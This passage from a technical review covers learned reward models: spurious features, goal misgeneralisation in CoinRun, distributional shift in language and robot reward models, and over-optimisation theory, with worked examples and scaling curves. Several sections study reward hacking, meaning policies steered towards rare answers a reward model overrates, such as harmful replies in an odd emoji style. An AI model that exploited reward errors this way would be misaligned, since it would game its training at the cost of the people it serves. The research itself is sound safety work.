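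If they are right, the reward model reproduces the labels faithfully, and the error is that the labels differ from the intended reward. But their experiments used published reward models and did not trace the scores back to individual labels, so they are better evidence for how selection amplifies a bias than for where the bias comes from. Other evidence suggests other causes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different language models scored answers differently even when trained on the same preference data. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model supplied the preferences while following written principles that discourage flattery and excessive agreement, but a reward fitted to those preferences still gave this behaviour a positive weight.

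Correcting one spurious feature can also make another more important. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a language model on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. The researchers prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a real correction from such a substitution, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. The substitution shows up in the answers the model writes after training, which the fixed set doesn't contain.

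### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

A policy can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in CoinRun, a game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0, which matched what the designers wanted. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

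The reward had not changed and was still correct. The agent had learned a habit that earned full reward as long as the coin stayed at the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from a loss of skill in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down, which is a loss of skill. When they instead replaced the expert with one that always went in the wrong order, the agent followed it competently and kept incurring penalties. It could observe these penalties but had never needed to use them in training.

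One way to tell the two failures apart is to score the bad behaviour with the learned reward. In the sphere task the score was negative, so the problem was in the policy. When Tien and colleagues did the same check on Reacher, their learned reward gave an average of 45.0 to the spinning policy and 3.4 to the policy that reached the target, so training had found a high-reward policy and the problem was in the reward.

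The two failures also need different remedies. A finished policy usually runs without its reward model, so correcting the reward doesn't change the policy until someone retrains it. The CoinRun experiment tested a finished policy on new levels, whereas the two-goal gridworld experiment trained new policies on an old reward. Success in one kind of test is weak evidence of success in the other.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a policy to minimise its largest expected regret over all levels, instead of maximising its average reward. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, a policy that always ignores it there loses 10 reward in that level but only 0.01 on average, which training can easily miss. Under the proposed objective, the loss of 10 counts in full. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training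 approximately maximises the average, but not under this objective. In its gridworld experiments, existing methods based on regret were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. This method also assumes that the training reward is right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a policy can misgeneralise from a goal that was already wrong.

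### Whether only behaviour matters

The gridworld result suggests an objection to focusing on features. People train a reward model to get a good policy, and if the policy does what the experts wanted, it seems not to matter whether the network was detecting reached goals or missing ones. Potential shaping shows that many different rewards lead to the same best policy, so a strict test of features would reject some rewards that work well. For example, doubling every score changes every value in a saliency map but not the best policy. A tiny change that swaps the best and second-best outcomes, however, can alter the policy completely.

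The objection is right about a reward that engineers use once, in an environment they have tested thoroughly. But good behaviour in one environment doesn't determine behaviour in the next. Suppose a headrest keeps the feeding robot's spoon in front of the person's face. The rewards −d and −|d| then produce the same behaviour, so watching the robot wouldn't reveal which one it had trained on. If someone removes the headrest and retrains the robot, −|d| brings the spoon to the mouth and −d sends it past the head.

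Knowing which features a reward depends on helps engineers predict which changes are dangerous. They could predict from the rule in the gridworld that a second goal would probably do no harm and that an object that deletes goals would be disastrous. A relearning test, which trains a new policy on the frozen reward, would reveal the problem only if someone had thought to include such an object.

Behaviour still has to be the final test, because a reward that uses the right features can combine them badly. But the less the future environment resembles the tested one, the more a claim about future behaviour depends on knowing which features affect the reward. Reward models are often used in conditions that differ from those in which they were tested. For example, language model developers apply published reward models to policies that did not exist when experts wrote the labels.

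## When prompts, tasks and environments change

A policy changes as it trains, so it produces some of the unfamiliar data that its reward model has to score. The rest comes from changes outside the training loop, such as when customers begin to write in another language, a laboratory buys a different robot, or a medical association revises its guidelines. Some of these changes affect only which behaviour the reward model has to score. Others change the score that a given behaviour deserves, and then even a reward model that perfectly reproduces the experts' old judgements gives wrong rewards.

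### Which changes alter the correct reward

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts by the part of the interaction that changed. They split the probability of a single step into five factors, which one can write as

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|o) p(s′|s, a) p(r|s, a, s′)

where s is the state of the world, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. The factors describe where the system starts, what its sensors show, how it acts, how the world responds and what reward follows. A shift, in their sense, requires a change in at least one factor, and the ordinary training of a policy doesn't count as one.

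Their taxonomy is about policies, but it also helps with reward models. The last factor determines whether the same behaviour still earns the same reward:

| Change | Example | Does the correct score for the same behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Parents start asking about children's medicines | No |
| New kinds of output | The policy answers in French, or in tables | No |
| Harder tasks | The robot has to stack ten blocks | No, but experts may be unable to judge the result |
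| Changed dynamics | The table becomes slippery | No if the model scores results, yes if it scores actions |
| Changed sensors | The camera moves to the other side of the table | Not for the scene, but the same image may need a different score |
| Changed standards | A guideline withdraws a treatment | Yes |

Changes to sensors and dynamics are harder to handle because they can make a reward model's scores wrong even when the goal stays the same. Suppose the task is to put the green block to the left of the red one, and someone moves the camera to the opposite side. Left and right are now reversed in every image, so a network that scored all the old images perfectly would reward the wrong arrangement. Similarly, a push that deserved a high score on a rough table may deserve a low one on a slippery table, where it topples the block. A model that scores the block's final position instead of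 the push doesn't have this second problem.

A perfect reward model would stay perfect if only the inputs, outputs or difficulty changed, but a real one makes errors, and the shift can make them more frequent. Suppose a model misjudges 5% of familiar comparisons and 40% of unusual ones, and the unusual ones make up 5% of the held-out data. Its measured error is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40%, or 6.75%. If unusual comparisons become half of the total, the error rises to 22.5%, though neither the model nor the experts have changed. The held-out error does not measure how well the model judges inputs that never appeared in the labelled data.

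The standard for judging answers can also change. If a new guideline reverses the verdict on 10% of answers, a reward model that was perfect before is now wrong on those 10%. A detector that looks for unfamiliar text can't detect this change, because the prompts and answers look the same as before.

Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another. In the experiments that Wibowo and colleagues ran and collected, the ranking of learning methods depended on which factor changed, and no method was best for every factor. Those experiments tested policies, but there is no obvious reason to expect reward models to be more uniform.

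### Translated prompts and summaries

An early study separated changes in the prompt from changes in the response. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an open reward model on comparisons between two English summaries of the same text. The prompt was the text to be summarised, and the responses were the summaries. The researchers used software to translate the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and averaged the results.

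They also measured calibration. A reward model's confidence in a comparison is the probability it gives to the response it prefers. If the model is well calibrated, it is right on about 70% of the pairs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.7. To measure the mismatch, the researchers sorted the comparisons into ten groups by confidence and computed the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

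where group m contains n_m of the N comparisons.

| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The model started 22.3 points above the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Translating the responses removed about 30% of that margin, and translating the prompts removed about 9%. Some of the loss may come from the translation itself. If the software blurred the difference between a good summary and a slightly worse one, the original label may no longer fit the translated pair.

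The prompts may have had little effect because the reward model made little use of them. In another experiment, LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted words at random. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. A model whose accuracy barely changes when the source text becomes nonsense is probably not checking whether the summary is faithful to it. The model may have relied largely on how well the summaries were written, which would make it robust to new prompts but poorly grounded in the source text.

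The researchers also varied the size of the shift by changing more or fewer words in the responses at random. As more words changed, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With more extreme changes, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on ordinary English. So confidence was most misleading near the edge of the training data. Good calibration far from the data is of limited use, because a model that guesses and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. LeVine and colleagues add that random edits don't represent any real shift, and that the original preference may no longer hold for badly garbled text. The translated responses behaved roughly like responses with 15% of their words changed, which is in the overconfident range.

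The team then tried to detect shifted comparisons from the scores alone. They borrowed the *energy score* from image classification:

S = −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two responses. High rewards give a low energy, which is supposed to indicate familiar data. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random shifted example as more unusual than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. The result was 73% for translated responses, 63% for translated prompts and 77% for both. With a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, the detector misclassified about 71% of the other when only the responses or only the prompts had been translated.

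A weakness in the formula may explain part of this. Two responses with rewards of 2 and 1 have an energy of −2.3, and two with rewards of −1 and −2 have an energy of 0.7. The second pair looks more unusual because its energy is higher, but it may just contain two bad summaries of a familiar kind. The energy score also depends partly on the absolute level of the rewards, which comparisons don't determine.

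### Other languages in newer reward models

Newer reward models start from language models that were trained on far more text in other languages. Even so, *mR3* (2025), which trains multilingual reward models, described existing ones as still worse outside English. Researchers often measure this with M-RewardBench, a translation of the English benchmark RewardBench. According to *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), professional translators translated the comparisons into 22 languages and people checked the results. Because the questions and answers are the same in every language, a gap in accuracy can't come from one language having harder questions.

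*CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters, and a general-purpose model used as a judge both beat the models that the benchmark's creators first tested. This is progress, but it doesn't show that the gap between languages has closed, because a model could beat the old baselines by gaining five points in both English and Greek, which would leave the gap unchanged.

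The benchmark also leaves out the languages where the gap is likely to be largest. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests judges that handle both images and text, notes that the benchmark includes no low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The paper's own benchmark adds Bengali and Kazakh, though a language model translated the text.

A reward model may also score answers higher in one language than in another, which accuracy within each language may not reveal. Suppose it gives two English answers scores of 2 and 1, and their Greek translations 4 and 3. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a policy that can choose its language can get a higher score by answering in Greek. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* uses matched translations to measure such offsets, comparing the scores that four reward models assign across 23 languages.

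Developers sometimes add a rule for outputs that the labels did not cover. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA handled responses that mixed languages while training two models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. If a prompt was entirely in English and the response was not, the response received a reward 10 below the lowest in the batch, regardless of the reward model's score.

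NVIDIA needed no such rule for unfinished answers. The reward model had not been trained on incomplete reasoning and usually gave it a low score, which usefully discouraged long-winded responses. NVIDIA was lucky that this error helped, because nothing in the training loss guarantees that unfamiliar text will score low.

### New exams and harder problems

The same issue arises with step-by-step labels in mathematics. LeVine and colleagues cite two early results. Lightman and colleagues, who created the PRM800K dataset of labels for individual solution steps, found that reward models performed worse on different science and mathematics questions. Clymer and colleagues, who assembled a collection of shifts called GENIES, found a similar decline across several kinds of change. They changed the prompts and responses together, so their tests measure how much performance fell but can't separate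 the effects of the two changes.

The score on a new exam could fall because the reward model judges badly or because the new questions are harder to solve. In a common test, called best-of-n selection, a language model writes several solutions to each question and the reward model picks the one it rates highest. If the language model finds a correct solution to only 40% of the questions, even a perfect reward model will score 40%. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need to compare this score with that of another way of choosing among the same solutions, such as taking the most common answer, and check whether the reward model's advantage has shrunk.

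Experts may also be unable to label harder problems. Developers then have to train the reward model on easy problems and hope that it can judge hard ones, which researchers call *easy-to-hard generalisation*. The case for it is strongest when labels apply to individual steps. The length of a proof doesn't affect whether one line of algebra follows from the line before, so a model that has learned to check single lines might be able to check a proof that no labeller could follow.

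The argument has two weak points. The first is that errors accumulate. If a model judges each step correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it judges every step of a five-step solution correctly 90% of the time, but every step of a thirty-step solution only 55% of the time. The second is that hard problems tend to contain kinds of step that easy ones lack, which may lower the model's accuracy per step. If that accuracy drops to 95%, the model judges all thirty steps correctly only 21% of the time.

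A recent robot experiment gives some idea of how a reward model trained on short tasks copes with longer ones. The team behind *Robometer* used it and a *RoboReward* model to train a robot arm by reinforcement learning. In both experiments, the policy succeeded 20% of the time before training:

| Reward used in training | One-stage task | Two-stage task |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboReward* | 55% | 20% |
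| *Robometer* | 85% | 70% |

With *RoboReward*, the arm made good progress on the short task and none on the longer one. The model often gave full reward for the wrong action, such as picking up the wrong object. In a two-stage task, such a mistake can also end the first stage too early, so the second stage starts from the wrong state. Each result comes from 20 trials, and *Robometer*'s own developers ran the comparison.

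A separate vision-language model divided the longer task into stages, so each reward model only had to decide when a stage was complete. This is a practical way to handle harder tasks because it turns them into a series of tasks like the labelled ones, but it works only if the task is divided correctly.

### Unfamiliar prompts during training

All the language experiments so far measured a reward model's judgements on fixed examples. NVIDIA's developers used a reward model's scores to train a policy. The reward model had 72 billion parameters and learned from 82,000 comparisons, including most of HelpSteer3. When the policy was trained on prompts unlike those in the comparisons, the rewards were often inaccurate or misleading, and training became unstable or collapsed.

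They responded by training the policy only on a subset of the prompts in the reward model's own training data, excluding all questions about mathematics and competitive programming. In an early experiment that included the mathematics prompts, the policy's score on AIME25, a difficult American mathematics competition, fell by 2%. The drop was small but avoidable, because a program can check the answers to such questions, and a later stage of training used such a program.

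The policy improved at mathematics even though this stage of training left the subject out. On AIME25, the 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before answering rose from 71.6% to 75.1%, and the larger one from 81.1% to 81.8%. The developers attribute the gains to shorter and less repetitive reasoning. So training with a reward model can improve a policy on a subject that the reward model scores unreliably, as long as the reward model is used to score only other subjects.

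The same team compared reward models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, trained on the same labels. Accuracy on RewardBench rose steadily with size, from 92.0% to 95.2%. They then used each model to train the same policy. The policy trained with the largest model scored best on Arena Hard after a correction for writing style, and scored about 3% higher on AIME25 than the policy trained with the smallest. The policy trained with the smallest model raised its reward by writing longer answers.

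Wang and colleagues conclude that larger reward models are more resilient to policy-induced shift, in which the policy writes unfamiliar answers. This is encouraging, but the comparison kept the set of prompts fixed, so it doesn't establish that a large reward model can handle unfamiliar prompts. The developers restricted the prompts even though they were using the largest reward model.

### When the standard changes

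*Nemotron-Cascade* also contains a clear example of a reward model that serves one standard well and another badly. The labels behind it recorded which answer people preferred. IFEval applies a different standard, since a program checks whether an answer obeys explicit constraints such as a word limit. The table follows the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer either with or without written reasoning:

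| Stage | Arena Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| After training on the reward model | 90.1 | 50.1 |
| After all later stages | 87.9 | 90.2 |

Training on human preferences raised the score on general requests by 20 points and lowered the IFEval score for following constraints by almost 21. The developers explain that qualities people prefer can conflict with strict constraints, and that the two sets of prompts were similar in content. More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped, because they reflected a different standard from IFEval's.

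The developers recovered the loss by adding a stage that rewards obedience to constraints. In their first attempt, the checking program gave full reward to a badly written summary as long as it was under the word limit, and the model's general answers got worse. The final model scored well by both standards, but its developers had to notice the conflict first, and a test on held-out preferences would not have revealed it.

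Similar mismatches appeared in the education study, where classifiers did best on labels from people with the same level of education, and in HelpSteer3, where engineers' preferences about code poorly predicted its correctness. In those cases the two standards existed at the same time. A standard that changes over time should cause the same kind of error, with the added difficulty that the old labels were right when the experts wrote them.

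### Robots in new scenes and with new bodies

Switching to a robot with a different body changes the data in several ways at once. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) lists differences in joints, contact with objects, possible actions, camera position and style of movement. A reward model that has learned what a finished stack looks like from one robot's camera may have trouble recognising one from another's.

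Tests differ in how much of this variation they include. *RoboReward* has 2,831 test examples from 14 types of robot. It splits its data by task description, so no task appears in both the training and test sets, but the same robots and scenes can. Models score each attempt from 1 to 5. The 8-billion-parameter *RoboReward* model was off by 0.67 on average, but by 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot from Tokyo. GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.28 on one laboratory's recordings to 1.37 on another's. A model's overall average error is therefore a poor predictor of its error in a particular laboratory.

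The same team also trained a real arm on two tasks in settings that the reward model had never seen:

| Reward used in training | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| *RoboReward*, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. *RoboReward* and the human judge differ by two trials on the drawer, which could easily be chance, and by five on the monkey, which isn't conclusive either. The improvement over the starting policy is too large to be chance. So a reward model with a noticeable average error can still be used to train a policy on a task in an unfamiliar setting.

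*Robometer* introduces a more demanding test, with 976 recordings made at three institutions. The recordings show six types of body, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from *Robometer*'s training data. The reward models had to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The measure is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. *Robometer* scored 0.64, against 0.50 and 0.47 for the smaller and larger *RoboReward* models. Without ties, these scores would mean the models ordered 82%, 75% and 74% of pairs correctly.

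A test that only checks whether scores rise over the course of successful recordings can completely miss the effect of a shift. *Robometer* reports a correlation between score and time of 0.92 on familiar data and 0.94 on the new set. But a version of the model trained only to predict progress reached 0.93 on the new set, while its τ was just 0.31. A model can get a high correlation by giving higher scores to later frames, whatever the robot is doing. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* warns that tests based only on steadily successful recordings can't distinguish progress from elapsed time.

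*D&A* (2026) ranks the methods differently. Its benchmark has 54 recordings of 14 tasks, with ten rewordings of each instruction, and half of the recordings show failures. The method it proposes prompts a general vision-language model, with no training on robot rewards, and scored 0.67. *Robometer* scored 0.56, *RoboReward* 0.43, and plain prompting of a general model 0.44. The benchmark is small, and the same team built it and proposed the winning method. Still, the result suggests that the advantage of training on robot labels can disappear when the scenes and the wording are both new.

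All these tests change several things at once. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, test two of these changes separately. They recorded 35 tasks under standard conditions, then with a different robot, and then with different lighting, backgrounds and clutter. The goals stay the same, so a perfect reward model would stay accurate under both changes.

Liu and colleagues tested reward models and general-purpose models on four groups of skills. Flora, a reward model that grades how far a task has been completed, had the highest overall score (53.0) among models given no example of the task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 48.3 and *Robometer* 32.8. Models did worst at recognising failure and recovery, where the highest score was 15.6. In these tests, a robot might drop an object, try to pick it up again and fail, and the score the model gives the robot should rise during the attempt and fall afterwards.

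Liu and colleagues report that the weaknesses persist with a new robot and in a new environment, but these weaknesses also appear under standard conditions. A low score in a new setting may therefore not be caused by the change. To measure the effect of a shift, researchers need to test the same skill before and after it.

### Larger models or broader data

A reward model may perform well on new data because it is larger, because it was trained on more varied labels, or because its pretraining already covered that data. Most comparisons change more than one of these factors, which makes it hard for developers to tell which one to improve.

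*RoboReward* offers the clearest evidence that broader labels help, because it kept the model's size fixed at 4 billion parameters. Most of its training data came from successful demonstrations on many robots, and the rest came from real successes and failures on a single type of robot. Leaving out the artificial failures made from the demonstrations raised the average error from 0.85 to 1.45 on the full benchmark, but the error stayed at about 0.80 on the part with the single robot.

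A developer who tested only on that robot would have seen no difference between the two versions. But the experiment changed the share of failures as well as the coverage. Without the artificial failures, every recording of the other robots had the highest score, so a network could match the labels by giving that score to any recording of those robots. The large error may come from this spurious rule rather than from a lack of variety. To separate these explanations, the developers would have to keep the share of failures constant and vary only the number of robots and scenes.

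The evidence on model and dataset size is mixed. The larger *RoboReward* model did better than the smaller one on *RoboReward*'s own benchmark, with an error of 0.67 against 0.85, but slightly worse on *Robometer*'s unfamiliar recordings. *Robometer*'s model reached a τ of 0.55 when trained on *RoboReward*'s data and 0.64 when trained on *Robometer*'s own larger dataset. So about a third of its advantage over the smaller *RoboReward* model came from the training method and the rest from the data. *Robometer*'s dataset had both more recordings and more kinds of recording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

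For language, NVIDIA's comparison of four sizes is cleaner because the labels stayed the same. It also included a 72-billion-parameter model that had first trained on about 15 million other preferences. This model learned faster but ended slightly lower on RewardBench than the one without that earlier training (94.1% against 95.2%), so extra labels evidently don't always help. But most of RewardBench may already have been familiar to both models, and the wider coverage from extra labels should help most on unfamiliar data.

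The effect of pretraining is harder to separate from that of model size. *Robometer* replaced its pretrained vision-language model, which had 4 billion parameters, with a 500-million-parameter network that lacked this pretraining, and τ fell from 0.64 to 0.01. The drop reflects both changes. The two effects are even harder to separate for models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, whose makers publish neither their size nor their training data. Researchers can record a scene that no model has seen, but they can't tell how many similar scenes were in the pretraining data.

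## Why low prediction error does not ensure a good policy

*Policy-induced shift* is the change in data that comes from training a policy on the reward model's own scores. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and behaviour can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Training therefore steers the policy towards overrated behaviour, although nobody intends it to. The reward model also has to score unfamiliar data when a laboratory moves a camera or a chatbot gains users in a new country, but nothing steers those data towards its mistakes.

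### The argument and the defences

The case that an accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy has four premises:

1. The reward model is accurate on average over its data.
2. Some behaviours are rare in those data.
3. An error on a rare behaviour barely changes the average.
4. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highly.

If the reward model overrates one of the rare behaviours that the policy can reach, training can make that behaviour common, which is called over-optimisation. This argument shows only that over-optimisation can happen. How often it does depends on how many rare behaviours the reward model overrates and how strongly training optimises for the predicted reward.

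Each of the usual defences denies one of the premises:

| Defence | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| Label what the policy now does | The behaviour is rare in the data |
| Search for overrated behaviour and give it extra weight in training | An error on a rare behaviour barely changes the average |
| Make the average error so small that no large error fits inside it | An error on a rare behaviour barely changes the average |
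| Penalise distance from the reference policy, or stop early | Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highly |

A test on held-out labels checks only that the reward model is accurate on average, which none of these defences disputes.

### A worked example

Suppose all of a chatbot's ordinary answers have a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. One bad answer, which the reference policy gives once in a thousand times, has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. The average error over the reference policy's answers is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, which would look excellent in a held-out test.

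The bad answer's learned reward is 0.5 higher than that of the others, so optimising the KL-penalised objective multiplies its odds by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 148, which raises the answer's probability from 0.001 to about 0.13.

| β | Probability of the bad answer | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
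| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Halving β squares the factor, so the policy changes abruptly. It gives the bad answer 34% of the time at β = 0.08 and 56% of the time at β = 0.07. An engineer who lowered β in small steps and watched the learned reward would see it steadily improve.

The example is extreme because the ordinary answers are all equally good, so training can raise the learned reward only by favoring the overrated answer. Suppose instead that a tenth of the answers are better than the rest, with a true and learned reward of 0.9. The average error is still 0.001. The average true reward rises from 0.54 under the reference policy to 0.82 at β = 0.1 and 0.84 at β = 0.05, then falls to 0.36 at β = 0.02. The learned reward climbs throughout, from 0.54 to 0.96. When good answers are available, moderate training shifts probability mostly to them rather than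 to the overrated one, so it does far more good than harm.

### Error-regret mismatch

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) worked out when this can happen in general. A reward model has an *error-regret mismatch* if its error is low on its data distribution but the policy that maximises it has high regret. They define regret as the true return lost compared with the best policy, divided by the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so it runs from 0 to 1. In the first version of the example, the policy at β = 0.05 has a regret of 0.96.

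Lukas Fluri's summary on the forum LessWrong explains the main results. They use a tolerated error ε, measured as a share of the true reward's range, and a tolerated regret L. A data distribution is *safe* if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. A single reward model within that error limit that leads to regret of L or more makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

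The positive result is that if the data give some probability to every action in every situation, a small enough ε makes them safe. As the average error approaches zero, the error on each action has to approach zero too, including the rare ones. The following condition is sufficient when there is no penalty on the policy:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × D_min × L

Here R is the true reward, J is the return and D_min is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action in the data. The return can vary by at most the range of R divided by 1 − γ, so the right-hand side is at most D_min × L/√2. If the rarest combination has a probability of one in a million and the tolerated regret L is 0.1, the average error has to be below 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues show that the condition is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much. A language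 model can write an enormous number of answers, so its D_min is too close to zero for the guarantee to have any practical use.

The negative result fixes ε in advance. The data are unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and its behaviour makes up less than ε of the data. A reward model can give that behaviour very high scores and match the true reward everywhere else, and its average error will still be below ε. Fluri's summary gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The labelled data may contain many harmful answers in plain English but almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could then penalise the plain answers and reward the emoji ones, and its measured error would barely change.

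Collecting different data may not solve this. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no behaviour in common, no data distribution is safe. For example, if ε = 0.01 and there are a hundred harmful styles of answer, at least one must make up 1% or less of the data.

Penalising distance from the reference policy gives only a limited guarantee. Fluri and colleagues prove that, with a small enough ε, the trained policy will have lower regret than the reference policy, provided that the reference was not already the best policy under the penalised true reward. But for any fixed ε and any fixed penalty, the data are unsafe if they contain too little of the worst possible behaviour. This is because a large enough error can overcome a fixed penalty, and an error on a rare answer can be very large without affecting the average much. In the example, at β = 0.1, raising the bad answer's learned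 reward from 1 to 2 increases the average error only from 0.001 to 0.002, but it increases the answer's probability from 0.13 to more than 0.999.

They prove a similar result for RLHF, where the labels are comparisons and the policy is trained with a KL penalty. Answers sampled from the reference policy are unsafe training data if, for every prompt, at least one bad answer is sufficiently unlikely under that policy. This condition probably holds for real language models, which concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

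These results concern the worst reward model that fits the data, but training does not select for the most harmful errors. A network that penalises harmful answers in English, French and Spanish will probably penalise them in Italian too, even if its training data included none in Italian. Fluri acknowledges in a summary that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and describes the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

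The worst case may still matter because a policy has very many rare behaviours to choose from. If a harmful answer has a million unusual phrasings and the reward model overrates one in 100,000, it overrates ten of them. But the worst case may not matter, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy actually writes. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never appear unless training first makes similar answers more common. The theorems also describe a policy that maximises its objective perfectly, and real training usually stops far short of that.

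### Bounds that follow the policy

The guarantee above depends on the rarest action in the data, even if the policy never takes it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound that depends on how far the policy has actually moved. It limits the gap between the objective that engineers calculate from a sample of answers, using the learned reward, and the objective they would get on all answers with the true reward. The bound is the sum of three terms:

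- *Sampling error*, because engineers use a limited number of prompts and answers.
- *Reward-shift error*, because the reward model learned from one distribution of prompts and answers and scores another.
- *KL-clipping error*, because engineers usually cap the terms they use to estimate the KL penalty.

The reward-shift error is at most

C × √(mean squared error on the training data)

where C is the square root of the average, over the training data, of (policy's probability / training probability)². If the policy's distribution matches the training data, C is 1. It grows when the policy makes rare behaviour common.

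In the first version of the worked example, the mean squared error is 0.001, and its square root is 0.032:

| Policy | C | Bound on the reward-shift error | Actual gap between learned and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| β = 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| β = 0.05 | 30 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The bound is almost exact for the two trained policies because they moved towards the only answer the reward model scores wrongly. A policy that moved as far towards a correctly scored answer would have the same C but no gap. The bound therefore measures how much an error could grow, while the actual damage depends on which answer the policy moves towards.

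Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy. If each factor is 3, the error could grow to nine times its training value. A reward model may therefore work for new customers and for a newly trained policy separately, but fail when both occur together.

The sampling error shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Sampling more answers to the same prompts helps less, because it gives no information about other prompts.

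Engineers estimate the KL penalty from the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for each sampled answer, and they often clip extreme values to keep training stable. At β = 0.05, this logarithm is 6.9 for the bad answer. Clipping it at 5 makes the penalty too small for the answer whose probability has grown most. This adds about 0.09 to the bound, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

In practice, nobody can calculate the whole bound. Calculating the mean squared error requires the true reward, which engineers cannot determine from comparisons, and C is infinite if the policy can do something that has zero probability in the training data. The bound is more useful as a guide to what engineers should reduce. They can lower C by labelling behaviour close to the policy's own, whereas more labels of the old kind can lower only the training error.

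### Scaling curves for over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly a learned reward diverges from the true one during optimisation. Collecting enough labels from people would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human rankings, as the true or "gold" reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, held out a tenth for validation, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

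The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The researchers fitted simple curves to the gold reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in gold reward. For best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning respectively,

R = d(a − b d)

R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. Broadly, a sets how fast the reward improves at first, and b sets how soon the improvement reverses. The reward peaks where its derivative is zero, which is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at a KL of 6.25 with a gain of 1.25, and the gain would fall to zero at a KL of 25.

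Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6), and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10). This is better evidence than a close fit to data they already had. But the formulas are empirical, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right near a KL of zero, where its slope approaches infinity.

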